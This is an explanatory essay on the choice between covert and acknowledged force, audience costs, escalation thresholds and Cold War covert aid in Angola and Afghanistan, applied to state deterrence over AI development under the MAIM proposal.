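# Covert or Acknowledged Force: Deterrent Signaling, Escalation Risk and Crises over AI Development

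## What separates secret from acknowledged force

A government that can disable part of a rival's strategic program, such as a reactor, centrifuge hall or data center, must also decide whether to admit doing so. Force is acknowledged, or overt, when whoever used it publicly admits responsibility. An operation is covert when its sponsor intends its role to be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. Political scientists and historians have studied the choice between them mainly through Cold War interventions, attacks on nuclear programs and, more recently, survey experiments. The choice now also arises for artificial intelligence because of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal for states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage projects that pursue it.

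Suppose that sabotage disables the cooling system at a rival's site and stops work there for six months. Claiming responsibility does not change the physical damage, but it affects who knows of the attack, who knows who carried it out, and what those people then feel obliged to do. An admission may frighten the rival's leaders into giving up the program, or it may put them under public pressure to retaliate. Silence spares them that pressure, but they may then simply buy better pumps and continue the program.

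### Four degrees of secrecy

*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) distinguishes two properties that the word "covert" combines, whether the sponsor's role is apparent and whether the sponsor acknowledges it. American directives treated the two as one. In 1948 the National Security Council defined covert operations as those in which US responsibility would not be evident to unauthorized persons, and which the government could plausibly disclaim if they were discovered. A 1981 executive order by President Reagan kept both conditions. By 1964, when Britain's foreign intelligence service and special forces were fighting undeclared wars in Yemen and Indonesia, British officials, by contrast, distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. In an untraceable operation, nobody would suspect Britain, or at worst nobody could prove its role. In a deniable one, there was arguable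 evidence of British involvement, but the government thought it politically feasible to deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations.

Taken separately, the two properties yield four situations short of admission, and the failed cooling system could produce any of them.

In an *apparent accident*, the rival's engineers blame a bad part or a careless operator. The attacker gains six months but sends no message, because nobody else knows there was an attack.

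When an attack has an *unknown author*, the engineers find the tampering but investigators cannot say who did it. Attribution, the judgment of who carried out an attack, can be more or less certain. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) points out that it can also be slow or fast, partial or complete, and private or public. A state with several enemies may suspect all of them or settle on the wrong one.

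Under *private attribution*, the rival's leaders know who used force against them, but their public does not. Cormac and Aldrich report that President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about Britain's operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen to send the people running it a Christmas card. Leaders in this position often have their own reasons to keep quiet. To prove a cyberattack in public, for instance, a government may have to reveal how it detects intrusions or draw attention to a weakness it has not yet repaired.

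An attack is *nominally covert* when public evidence makes the attacker obvious but the attacker does not admit responsibility. The usual example is the soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine in 2014. Moscow denied sending them, though hardly anyone doubted where they came from. Sukin and Hedgecock use such cases to separate uncertainty, which is about how confidently others can identify the attacker, from deniability, which is about the political conditions that let an attacker disown the act. An attacker can create those conditions even when there is little doubt about who is responsible, by choosing a deniable actor or a deniable means. If the actor is a militia, outsiders may know who pays it but not whether the payer ordered a particular attack. If the means is a cyber operation, most people understand it poorly, and experts cannot always publish the evidence.

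All four are unclaimed attacks, meaning that the attacker either stays silent about its responsibility or denies it. Silence and denial are not quite the same. Alexandra Perina, a former State Department lawyer whom Cormac and Aldrich quote, observed that when a government denies involvement in some cases, its refusal to comment in others sounds a little like a confession.

An attack becomes acknowledged force only when the attacker admits to it. The attacker has much less control over the boundaries between kinds of unclaimed attack. An engineer may notice the altered part, an official may talk to a newspaper, or the rival's government may decide to publish its evidence. A government that makes an attack look like an accident therefore cannot be sure that it will continue to be seen as one. The government can admit the attack later, as President Putin eventually did over Ukraine, but it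 cannot withdraw an admission once made.

### Who learns what

Whether force is secret depends on the audience, and at least four audiences matter: the rival's leaders, the rival's public, the attacker's own public, and allies and other third states.

| Situation | Rival leaders | Rival public | Attacker's own public | Allies and third states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent accident | A breakdown | A breakdown, or nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the attacker confides in an ally |
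| Unknown author | An attack and a list of suspects | Whatever their government chooses to release | Rumor at most | Suspicions, perhaps some shared intelligence |
| Private attribution | An attack and its author | Nothing, or an attack without a named author | Usually nothing | Sometimes the author, through intelligence channels |
| Nominally covert | An attack and its author | Strong evidence, set against a denial or silence | The same, often with leaks from officials | The same, with room to claim doubt |
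| Acknowledged force | The author, and any reason or limit the author states | The same | The same | The same |

The attacker may want different things from each audience. At home, visible action can help a leader politically even when it fails. After the Bay of Pigs, the CIA's botched and barely disguised attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro in 1961, President Kennedy was astounded to find his approval rating at 82 percent. Officials can also inform their own public without formally acknowledging an operation. Unnamed American officials planted favorable stories about the CIA's drone campaign in Yemen that mentioned Yemen's consent, while the program stayed classified and the Yemeni government's role was not formally acknowledged. An unacknowledged role can also give third states an excuse not to respond. Cormac and Aldrich argue that Russian denials in Ukraine hindered decision-making in NATO,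 a cumbersome alliance.

An attacker that wants to change a rival's policy most needs to reach the rival's leaders, but they may miss the message. British special forces raided Indonesian positions in the mid-1960s partly to deter further attacks, but communication inside the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids did not have the intended effect. Audiences can also come to believe things that are false. During the insurgency in Iraq, there was a rumor that the CIA was flying in suicide bombers to punish the Iraqis. A state known for unacknowledged operations may likewise be blamed for an accidental breakdown.

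### Resolve and the ways of showing it

An attacker usually hopes to convey *resolve*, its willingness to accept losses and risks to get its way in a dispute. A government that would accept missile strikes on its own bases rather than let its rival finish a program has more resolve than one that would go no further than sanctions. But both governments have reason to sound equally determined, so the rival can learn little about their resolve from words alone.

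A *costly signal* is an act that reveals a state's resolve because a less resolved state would find it too expensive or risky to copy. Sending aircrews through defended airspace is one, since a government with only a mild interest in the target would not risk their lives. A signal can be costly in two ways. A *sunk cost* is one that the state incurs when it sends the signal, whatever happens afterwards, such as the fuel and wages needed to move an army to the border. A state *ties its hands* when it makes a commitment that will harm it only if it later backs down, as when a president promises on television to destroy any rebuilt facility. The political penalty for breaking such a promise is an *audience cost*.

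Real actions often both sink costs and tie the state's hands, as *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2004) argues of mobilization. The state must pay for its troops whatever the outcome, and the troops also raise its chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive relative to retreat. Secret sabotage can also sink costs, because the attacker uses up agents, equipment and years of preparation whether or not the machine breaks. But a rival that does not see those costs cannot learn anything from them, and the attacker has made no public promise that would tie its hands.

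Not every resolved state wants its resolve known. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, analyzes a crisis in which a convincing signal would probably lead the other side to prepare for war. The resolved state therefore keeps quiet and acts like an unresolved one to catch its opponent unprepared. Signaling theory usually focuses on the reverse problem, in which weak states imitate strong ones. By staying quiet, the resolved state sometimes loses a concession, because its opponent would have given way to avoid a war had it known what was coming. A rival's silence may therefore reflect either indifference or a plan to catch its opponent off guard.

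### Escalation and conspicuous limits

*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. This definition comes from *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues that the American research organization RAND published in 2008 for the US Air Force. By this definition, an increase in violence is escalation only if it crosses such a threshold. In the Second World War, American submarines went from sinking few Japanese merchant ships to wrecking Japan's economy without any single action that crossed one. The atomic bomb on Hiroshima did less damage than the first firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier, yet leaders on both sides saw it as the start of a new phase of the war.

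Thresholds depend on what each side perceives, so one side can cross a line without realizing it. In 1995 NATO planners attacked an air-defense target in Bosnia with cruise missiles because these suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced such missiles before in that conflict, saw them as a major escalation. The RAND researchers call this *inadvertent* escalation, meaning a deliberate act that the side taking it does not consider escalatory. They distinguish it from *deliberate* escalation, in which a state crosses a line on purpose, and from *accidental* escalation, such as when a crew bombs the wrong building. Peacetime sabotage can lead to any of the three. For example, an attacker may consider ruining a cooling system milder than bombing but cannot be sure that the rival will agree.

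A *threshold* is a conspicuous line that rivals can recognize as a limit, such as the first use of a type of weapon. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that some lines hold without any agreement because they help rivals coordinate. Two sides that cannot talk freely must each guess which limit the other will observe, and they can converge only on one that stands out. His best-known example is poison gas in the Second World War. A limit of "no gas" needed no explanation, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Rivers and coastlines also stand out, which helps explain why the Taiwan Strait made a stable line when a boundary partway across the island would not have.

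A workable limit generally has to differ from its alternatives in kind, because a difference of degree gives neither side an obvious place to stop. The United States could show that it was limiting its help to French forces in Indochina by sending material but no people. If it had sent some ground troops, it could not have persuaded anyone that the number would stay fixed. Schelling used this argument to explain where rivals are likely to find a limit, but did not claim that it shows whether they will find one in time.

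Public admission fits the rule fairly well, because a government either takes responsibility or does not. The classic test case is the Soviet pilots who fought secretly in the Korean War. Cormac and Aldrich would draw the line less sharply, since they place acknowledgment and denial at the ends of a continuum, with hints, leaks and "no comment" in between. Their evidence shows that governments constantly use these intermediate options. Still, everyone can recognize an official statement of responsibility much more easily than the difference between a broad hint and a slightly broader one.

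Acknowledging an attack also lets the attacker propose a limit. Schelling imagines two parachutists on a plane. Before it fails, one remarks that if he ever had to find someone on the ground, he would head for the highest hill. After they jump, the other will go to the hill even if he thinks the idea is stupid, because it is the only proposal either of them has heard. A government that says it has struck one facility and intends to strike no others makes a similar proposal, which can work without the rival's consent. A secret attacker can make that proposal only through a private channel, if at all. A stated limit matters more for sabotage than for battlefield fighting, where the location of the first attack already suggests a boundary.

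The best-known attempt to put thresholds in order is the escalation ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, published in *On Escalation* in 1965. The Harvard Crimson's review (1965) described forty-four rungs and six thresholds, from an "ostensible crisis," in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war," in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, the first three rungs cover diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations, and a "Don't Rock the Boat" threshold separates them from the "traditional crisis" above. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn called the ladder a "methodological device" for listing options and denied that any path up it was inevitable. He thought that once a war had begun, the clearest line was between using and not using nuclear weapons, and he warned that states can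 seldom restore a convention after breaking it.

The ladder is a flawed model of sabotage. More than half of its rungs involve nuclear weapons, so it says little about conflict below open war. It also puts every act in a single order, although rivals may disagree about whether killing a leader is worse than insulting a religion. And states do stumble into wars, whereas "you cannot fall up a ladder," as the RAND researchers put it. They prefer the image of climbers moving along a steep ravine, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

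### Two separate questions

Whether to admit an attack depends on two questions that writers on deterrence often merge. One is whether the attack changes what the rival does. If the rival rebuilds a destroyed machine, the attack has only delayed its program. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks can weaken an adversary or signal an interest but often do little on their own to deter or coerce. Cormac and Aldrich are more hopeful, and argue that an open secret can show resolve without starting a war. Many of their examples establish that leaders meant to send a message, which is weaker evidence than proof that a rival received it and changed course.

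The other question is how likely the rival is to retaliate, and how severely. In an experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy, Sukin and Hedgecock found that deniable attacks made retaliation more likely but less intense. Cadets judging hypothetical attacks may not respond as heads of government would, but the result is a good reason to stop asking only whether secrecy is "escalatory." If sabotage carried a 60 percent chance of a minor cyberattack in return, and an acknowledged airstrike a 20 percent chance of war, a government that wanted to minimize the chance of any retaliation would choose the airstrike, while one that mainly feared war would choose sabotage.

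## Public threats and the cost of backing down

The case for admitting an attack rests largely on a theory about threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides keep taking losses until one gives up. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. Escalating, through another public threat or show of force, adds to the audience cost of backing down later. A leader who gives way on the first day loses only whatever was in dispute, but after a month of speeches and troop movements, that leader would also have to face voters who remember the threats.

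### A worked example

Suppose states A and B both want something worth 100 points to each. If they fight over it, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and loses 60 points from the war itself, whoever wins. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10 to A, while backing down is worth 0. A would rather back down than fight, and if B knows this, it can ignore A's threats.

Now suppose A's president promises on television to fight unless B gives way, and voters would punish a retreat with an audience cost of 20. Backing down is now worth −20 to A and war is still worth −10, so A would fight. B has made no promises, so conceding is worth 0 to B and fighting is worth −10. B therefore concedes, and A gets the full 100 without incurring the audience cost.

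B's leaders can make speeches too. If they would also lose 20 by giving way, conceding is worth −20 to B and war −10, so B will fight as well. Each state ends up with −10, although each would have accepted 0 before the speeches. Fearon calls this "lock in." Here, any audience cost above 10 produces it, because war is 10 worse than a quiet retreat.

The outcome depends largely on which side becomes locked in first. If A's audience cost grows by 5 points a day and B's by 2, then on the third day A faces a cost of 15 and will fight, while B faces only 6 and still prefers to concede. If both costs grow by 5 a day, they pass 10 at the same time, and neither side will concede after that. Fearon therefore predicted that the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, would always be less likely to back down.

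Leaders in the model do not know exactly how their opponent values war, but they learn about it by watching how long the opponent keeps escalating. A government that valued the prize at 200 would value war at 0.5 × 200 − 60 = 40, so it could make public promises without much worry. A government that valued war at −10 would have more reason to drop out before the penalty for backing down grew. The longer a government keeps escalating, the more likely it is to be willing to fight.

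Fearon also concluded that publicly known military strength and interests have no direct effect once a crisis has begun. Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that the model assumes leaders already took these into account when deciding whether to start the crisis. The outcome then depends on what happens during the crisis, above all on audience costs.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

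In a second model, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares tying hands in this way with sinking costs. Suppose A spends 20 on moving troops instead of making a promise. War is now worth −30 and backing down −20, so A still prefers backing down, by the same 10 points. The spending can help A only if it convinces B that A is resolved.

But spending 20 is too little to convince B. If B gave way to any state that spent 20, a state that valued the prize at 100 and had no intention of fighting would spend it too. To separate the two kinds of state, the signal would have to require spending about 100. A state that valued the prize at 200 would still send it, because it would gain a net 100 if B conceded, compared with 40 from fighting.

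A state loses less by sending a tied-hands signal because it loses nothing if its rival concedes. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He also found that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, so any state that sends one will fight if its opponent resists. This result depends on treating the two kinds separately. Slantchev found that bluffing is possible in a model of mobilization that combines them, so a rival that sees an army at the border cannot be certain that it will be used.

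### From threats to admitted strikes

An admitted strike goes further than a threat, but it can tie the attacker's hands in the same way. How far it does so depends on what the attacker says about the strike. A government that announces it has destroyed a facility and considers the matter closed has made no promise it could later break. If it says it will destroy anything the rival rebuilds, it must strike again or break its promise when satellite photographs show new construction. With the earlier numbers, a government that had said nothing would be wrong to launch a second strike that led to a war worth −10, but one facing an audience cost of 20 would do better to launch it.

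Voters may also treat the first strike as a commitment. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck report that earlier experiments by Michael Tomz found higher audience costs when a country backed down after fighting had begun. Snyder and Borghard are wary of extending the theory to such cases, because any serious use of force shows how well force works. A leader who stops after one strike may have learned that the war is not worth fighting, and voters may see the decision to stop as good sense.

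An attacker's admission can also commit the target's leaders to retaliate, even if they have promised nothing. Suppose that retaliating would lead to a war worth −10 to them, while letting the attack pass is worth 0 as long as few people know who was behind it. Once the attacker claims responsibility, restraint may look like submission. If the public would impose a penalty of 20 for restraint, retaliation becomes the better choice, at −10 rather than −20. This penalty is not an audience cost in the strict sense, because the leaders have not broken their word. Schelling described the same problem in the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other to see who swerves, and anyone who publicly declines an invitation to play has already lost.

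The two penalties work the same way in the calculation, but a leader who issues a threat limits their own choices, whereas an attacker who claims responsibility for a strike limits those of the target's leaders, who had no say in it.

### Letting a rival give way in private

Fearon's first model suggests that leaders should always make their threats public, since a private threat does not commit them to act. But Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, gave the state receiving the threat a domestic audience as well, and found that a private threat can be just as effective as a fully credible public one. The private threat is less credible, but it lets the target's leaders concede without being punished at home.

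With the earlier numbers, a private threat can succeed where a public one cannot. If A threatens B in public and is certain to fight, B loses 20 by conceding and 10 by fighting, so it fights. If A makes the same threat in private, B loses nothing by conceding. By resisting, it would lose 10 if A attacked and gain 100 if A was bluffing. B will therefore concede only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 91 percent, which is a demanding standard.

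The worse war would be for B, the less likely an attack has to seem for a private threat to work. If war were worth −100 to B, a public threat that was certain to be carried out would work, because conceding at −20 would be far better than fighting. But a private threat would also work as long as B put the chance of an attack above 50 percent. Private threats are therefore most useful when both sides dread the war and the target's leaders would be badly hurt by a visible retreat. The target must also be able to hide the concession itself, which is possible if it is canceling an equipment order but not if it is dismantling a well-known reactor.

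Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the dispute over the Alaska-Canada boundary. In 1903, Britain accepted a settlement that largely favored the United States, after President Theodore Roosevelt had warned privately that he might send troops.

Broader evidence suggests that governments take private messages seriously. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) used machine learning to analyze more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, comparing what Soviet leaders said in public and in private with how the White House judged their resolve. Soviet actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones, which were also noisier. But Soviet leaders did not depend on voters, so even Fearon would not have expected their public statements to tie their hands as firmly as an American president's.

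### Survey experiments

The theory assumes that the public punishes leaders for empty threats. Tomz tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by giving Americans different versions of the same hypothetical crisis. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another the president threatened to use force and then did not. The difference in approval between the two is the audience cost. Snyder and Borghard report that Tomz found high costs even after accounting for respondents' views of the policy itself. When asked why they disapproved, respondents tended to mention the president's inconsistency, lost credibility and general incompetence.

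According to Trager and Vavreck, Tomz found no evidence that presidents could control the size of audience costs before fighting began, for instance by adding a display of force to a verbal threat. This is a problem for Fearon's model, in which leaders signal by choosing how large an audience cost to take on. Trager and Vavreck examined this more closely and found that audience costs could be large enough for a president to prefer a war the country would not win to backing down.

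People may give a president who threatens and then retreats a lower rating because they dislike the retreat or because they dislike the threat. *Two Types of Audience Costs* summarizes an experiment by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger designed to separate these reactions. They found that people punish both inconsistency and belligerence, and that the balance between the two depends heavily on who the leader's supporters are.

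Only the penalty for inconsistency helps commit a leader to carrying out a threat. Suppose the audience cost of 20 consists of 12 for breaking the promise and 8 for making a belligerent threat at all. The leader incurs the 8 even by going to war, so war is worth −18 and backing down −20, and the threat is barely credible. If the two figures were reversed, war would be worth −22 and the leader would back down. An experiment that reports only the total cannot distinguish these two cases. Kertzer and Brutger therefore suggest that traditional models may overestimate how well leaders can signal resolve by putting their consistency at stake.

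Party loyalty seems to affect audience costs less than what a president can tell the public about backing down. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *An Experiment on Political Polarization and Audience Costs*, surveyed Americans during the 2016 presidential transition and found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump. In surveys by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz that Snyder and Borghard discuss, audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could cite new information that made backing down prudent.

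All these experiments draw attention to the broken promise in a way that news coverage of a real crisis may not. Respondents read a short account in which a president says one thing and does another, while voters in a real crisis also hear the government's excuses, the opposition's arguments and a lot of unrelated news.

### The historical record

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945, choosing those where such costs were most likely to appear, and found hardly any. Their clearest case is the Suez crisis of 1956. After President Nasser of Egypt nationalized the canal, Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to withdraw its forces from the canal and accept a temporary occupation. When Nasser refused, they bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, then withdrew under American financial pressure. According to the theory, the British prime minister,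 Anthony Eden, should have been punished severely at home for achieving so little after such a clear ultimatum.

The British public did not punish Anthony Eden for backing down in the Suez crisis, because more people had opposed the ultimatum than supported it. In September 1956, 49 percent opposed issuing one and 34 percent supported it. Shortly after the cease-fire, 53 percent agreed with Eden's handling of the situation. He resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In France, the share of people satisfied with Guy Mollet, the head of government, rose from 29 percent before the crisis to 39 percent the following March.

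President Carter did suffer politically over the hostages that Iran seized in November 1979, but Snyder and Borghard argue that this was not because he failed to carry out his threats. By January 1980, three months before he publicly threatened military action to free the hostages, 58 percent of Americans already thought he should have acted more strongly. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions fell short of his threats, though they acknowledge that pollsters never asked that exact question. Carter's earlier warnings, some private, seem to have stopped Iran from harming the hostages or putting them on trial. Snyder and Borghard conclude that what he demanded mattered more than whether he demanded it in public.

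Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, favored a hard line throughout the border dispute that led to war with China in 1962, so his own public words do not seem to have forced him into it. He published India's diplomatic correspondence, which enraged the public, and reportedly said that he would lose office if he compromised on territory. But he ordered troops forward into the disputed territory at the end of 1960, when public interest in the dispute had died down.

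Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who fear the penalty avoid making empty threats, so it is rarely observed. Snyder and Borghard accept that this happens but note that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can study what follows. They add that leaders usually avoid committing themselves in the first place, warning of "grave consequences" without saying what or when. If the rival defies them, these leaders can say that circumstances have changed. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion. According to Wikipedia's entry *Audience cost*, he examined a dozen great-power crises and found no sign of audience costs in them.

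Statistical work gives the theory more support. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco estimated audience costs from disputes between pairs of countries. In 80 percent of pairs, raising both countries' audience costs by the same amount made long-run peace more likely, partly because countries avoid starting disputes with opponents that would find it hard to back down. However, leaders whose countries have a rival state face smaller penalties for backing down, which makes public threats less useful between the states most likely to attack each other's strategic programs.

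The historical criticism weakens the case for acknowledging an attack more than the case against it. Snyder and Borghard found little evidence that the public punishes leaders simply for breaking threats, but plenty that it cares about national honor whether or not its leader has threatened anyone. If they are right, an attacker gains less credibility than Fearon supposed by publicly promising to strike again, but the target's leaders still come under pressure once their public learns who attacked them.

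Leaders under such pressure may be able to satisfy it with a minor cyberattack. Shandler (2026), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, asked survey participants to judge a president who had threatened force and then used either cyber or conventional force. Participants considered even brief, inconsequential cyberattacks forceful enough to meet the threat. This differs from Tomz's view that a token use of force leaves a leader more exposed, perhaps because voters can see that a small landing has failed but can't easily judge a cyberattack. The operation can only satisfy the public if they hear about it, so the leader must at least leak it.

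### Autocratic audiences

Fearon expected democracies to make more credible threats because their leaders answer to voters. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist, argued in 2008 that many autocrats also answer to party officials or generals, who can punish a leader for backing down if they have reason to and can coordinate. Foreign governments will take the leader's threats more seriously if they can see that this might happen. Weeks found that most autocracies generate audience costs about as well as democracies do. The main exceptions are regimes in which one person controls the army and the party too completely to be removed.

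An autocrat who receives a threat must also understand the penalties a democratic leader faces for backing down, and Snyder and Borghard doubt that many do. According to research they cite, Mao Zedong mistook criticism in the Indian press for the Indian government's position. Nasser understood British politics better, but what he saw encouraged him to resist. After watching film of an antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square, he dropped his plan to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war.

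Jessica Chen Weiss, who has studied nationalist protest in China, argues that ordinary citizens can matter in autocracies too. The Chinese government can usually stop an anti-foreign demonstration early on, but this becomes harder as the crowd grows, and the crowd may turn against the government. Allowing protests is therefore a risky way to show resolve, and preventing them shows a wish to settle. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called a mistake, the government allowed large protests. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided, it kept students off the streets, and the two governments negotiated the crew's release.

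Snyder and Borghard would not call this an audience cost, since the protesters are angry at a foreign country and not at a broken promise. But it may matter more than audience costs to a state deciding whether to admit an attack on a Chinese program. In both crises the Chinese public knew the United States was involved, and the government could decide only how much anger to allow. If an attack were unclaimed and few people had noticed it, the government could also decide whether to tell the public.

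## Secret aid in Angola and Afghanistan as a message between rivals

In March 1969 President Nixon began bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia. He hid the raids from the American public and most of Congress, but could not hide them from the North Vietnamese. *Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo 2017) treats the bombing as evidence that leaders use covert action to convey intentions and coerce adversaries. Most earlier research had assumed that governments choose secrecy when they do not want to send a signal.

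The two political scientists accept that a secret act lacks the publicity that creates audience costs. They argue that it can still reveal resolve to rival states and local allies, because both tend to notice the act and can see the resources committed or the risks taken. They test this argument against declassified records of Soviet and American covert interventions in Angola and Afghanistan, especially programs that armed local fighters.

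### How rivals read a secret act

A covert arms program rarely stays completely secret because it needs ships, airfields, middlemen and recipients who may talk. The historian Adrian Hänni, writing for Centrum Balticum, explains that a government can use this partial visibility to send a message. According to a Lawfare review of a later book by Carson, rival great powers in the wars it covers were often well aware of each other's secret activity.

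Angola shows how much rivals could know about each other's secret aid. It was a Portuguese colony due to become independent in November 1975, and three movements were competing to rule it. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the Marxist MPLA, led by Agostinho Neto. The United States backed the FNLA, led by Holden Roberto, and UNITA, led by Jonas Savimbi. A secret White House memorandum to President Ford described the Soviets and the Chinese as already playing an active, "clandestine" role there. According to *Memorandum of Conversation*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Ford said in July 1975 that he had read that China was supporting Savimbi and the Soviets were behind Neto.

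American aid was not hard to detect either. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* for 8 August covers a meeting of the 40 Committee, the senior officials who oversaw covert operations. The State Department's intelligence chief, William Hyland, warned the committee that Roberto was talking jubilantly about the aid he was getting, and the CIA director, William Colby, said his agency was publicizing Soviet arms shipments "everywhere but in the U.S."

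A rival that notices an operation must still work out what it means. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that states share a rough understanding of what covert acts usually indicate. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), the political scientist Dan Reiter gives the example of calling soldiers "volunteers," a convention that marks an intervention as covert even when nobody is fooled. He notes that scholars have not explained where such conventions come from.

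Rivals can also draw conclusions from a change in the kind of weapon supplied. For years the CIA gave the mujahideen, the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army, mainly Soviet-designed arms bought from countries such as China and Egypt, so a captured rifle was little proof of American involvement. In 1986 it began sending Stingers, American-made anti-aircraft missiles. A Soviet officer who found a Stinger launcher could tell that Washington now cared less about hiding its role.

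American leaders generally assumed that Cuba was acting for Moscow in Angola. Robb (2024), in *The Limits of Covert Action in an Election Year*, notes that Cuba had decided to help the MPLA without consulting the Soviets. Gleijeses, in *Havana's Policy in Africa, 1959-76*, uses Cuban archives to challenge the idea that Cuba was merely a Soviet client. American officials could therefore count Cuban soldiers correctly and still mistake Cuban resolve for Soviet resolve.

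### Resources that cannot be recovered

The first reason Carson and Yarhi-Milo give for believing a covert signal is that the sender has sunk costs into it, in this case the money and weapons given to a rebel army. According to Robb, the Ford administration gave the CIA $6 million for its Angola operation in July 1975 and had raised the budget to $25 million by August.

Each side's officials tried to work out what the other was spending. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* of a meeting in early 1976, George Bush, the new CIA director, reported an estimate that the Soviets and Cubans had spent about $88 million on Angola in January alone. That was more than three times the CIA's budget for its whole Angola operation as of the previous August.

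The estimate shows that American officials were watching Soviet and Cuban spending, but not what they concluded from it. Robb quotes remarks by Secretary of State Kissinger that are more informative. Kissinger told his staff that Angola mattered because the Soviets had intervened 8,000 miles from home and turned the country's third-largest movement into its largest. In an earlier meeting, he had worried that neighboring countries would see Angola go communist and conclude that the United States had no will. He saw the Soviet effort as evidence of resolve and wanted the American program to show African governments that the United States had resolve too.

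Among African leaders, Washington most needed to convince Mobutu Sese Seko, the president of Zaire, whose country was the FNLA's main supply route. It sent an ambassador to tell him that it was determined to prevent an MPLA victory. Mobutu asked for a "concrete demonstration," meaning more aid for Zaire and CIA weapons for the MPLA's enemies, and threatened to abandon the FNLA and accept an MPLA government if he didn't get it. Ford agreed. Mobutu's demand fits the theory well, since he wanted to see spending before he believed a promise. But Robb thinks he was also exploiting American worries to get more money, in which case he would have asked for proof however much he trusted Washington.

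In Afghanistan, the corresponding ally was Pakistan, whose intelligence service distributed the weapons and could therefore see every increase. American spending on the program grew from tens of millions of dollars in 1980 to around $600 million a year by 1987. Carson and Yarhi-Milo conclude that both local partners and adversaries used covert aid in these wars to judge resolve.

### The risk that the rival will respond

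Covert aid can also send a credible message because it risks provoking the rival to do more. A government that would give up as soon as the contest grew has reason not to start one, so a government that sends aid shows it is ready for at least some response.

In June 1975, Colby and James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, warned Ford of this risk, telling him that Moscow would match any increase in American support. He approved the increase anyway. The war then grew much as they had predicted, with Moscow sending more weapons. After South Africa invaded to help the MPLA's opponents, Fidel Castro ordered a large intervention that eventually brought roughly 40,000 Cuban military personnel to Angola.

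Ford had shown that he was willing to risk a larger war, but this did not deter the other side. A rival may believe that a government is resolved and still think it can outspend or outfight it, and may also have more at stake. Africa Is Country's *Kissinger’s secret war in Angola* (2023) describes the CIA renewing its support for the FNLA less than a week after the three movements agreed in January 1975 to share power until elections, an agreement Washington had publicly endorsed. If Moscow detected the money, it could reasonably see the funding as an attempt to defeat the MPLA and a reason to send help.

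In the Afghan war, much of the danger fell on Pakistan, because the Soviets could bomb it, arm its domestic enemies or, at worst, invade. Its president, Zia ul-Haq, wanted the rebels to hurt the Soviet army without provoking a Soviet attack on his country. When he still let more and better weapons through, Soviet leaders could infer that Pakistan had become more willing to run that risk, and that the United States was willing to expose an ally to it.

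### The risk of exposure at home

The third source of credibility is the political damage a leader would suffer if the operation became public. When domestic opposition to an intervention is strong, a president who proceeds in secret shows foreign observers that he is more hawkish and more willing to take risks than his political opponents.

Ford's position in 1975 closely fits this description. South Vietnam had just fallen, a Senate committee was investigating the CIA, and he faced an election the next year. When Colby warned him that a larger program was more likely to become public and would bring a "great deal of criticism," Ford replied that they could not "worry about six Committees if we do what's right." Colby told Kissinger that he was scared of Congress, and Kissinger answered that he was scared of losing Angola.

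Within months, the press exposed South Africa's invasion, and critics accused the administration of helping an apartheid government to crush a Black nationalist movement. On 19 December 1975 the Senate voted to cut off the money, and Ford, who remembered Nixon's fate, decided not to defy the Senate. Kissinger could not deliver the "people, guns and helicopters" for the FNLA that he had promised Zaire's foreign affairs commissioner shortly before the vote.

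Domestic risk therefore shows a rival that the president cares enough to endanger his career, but also that the secret program may end once people hear about it. Soviet officials who knew American politics had good reason to wait for that. Public commitments have less of this weakness, because the people who could stop the policy already know about it.

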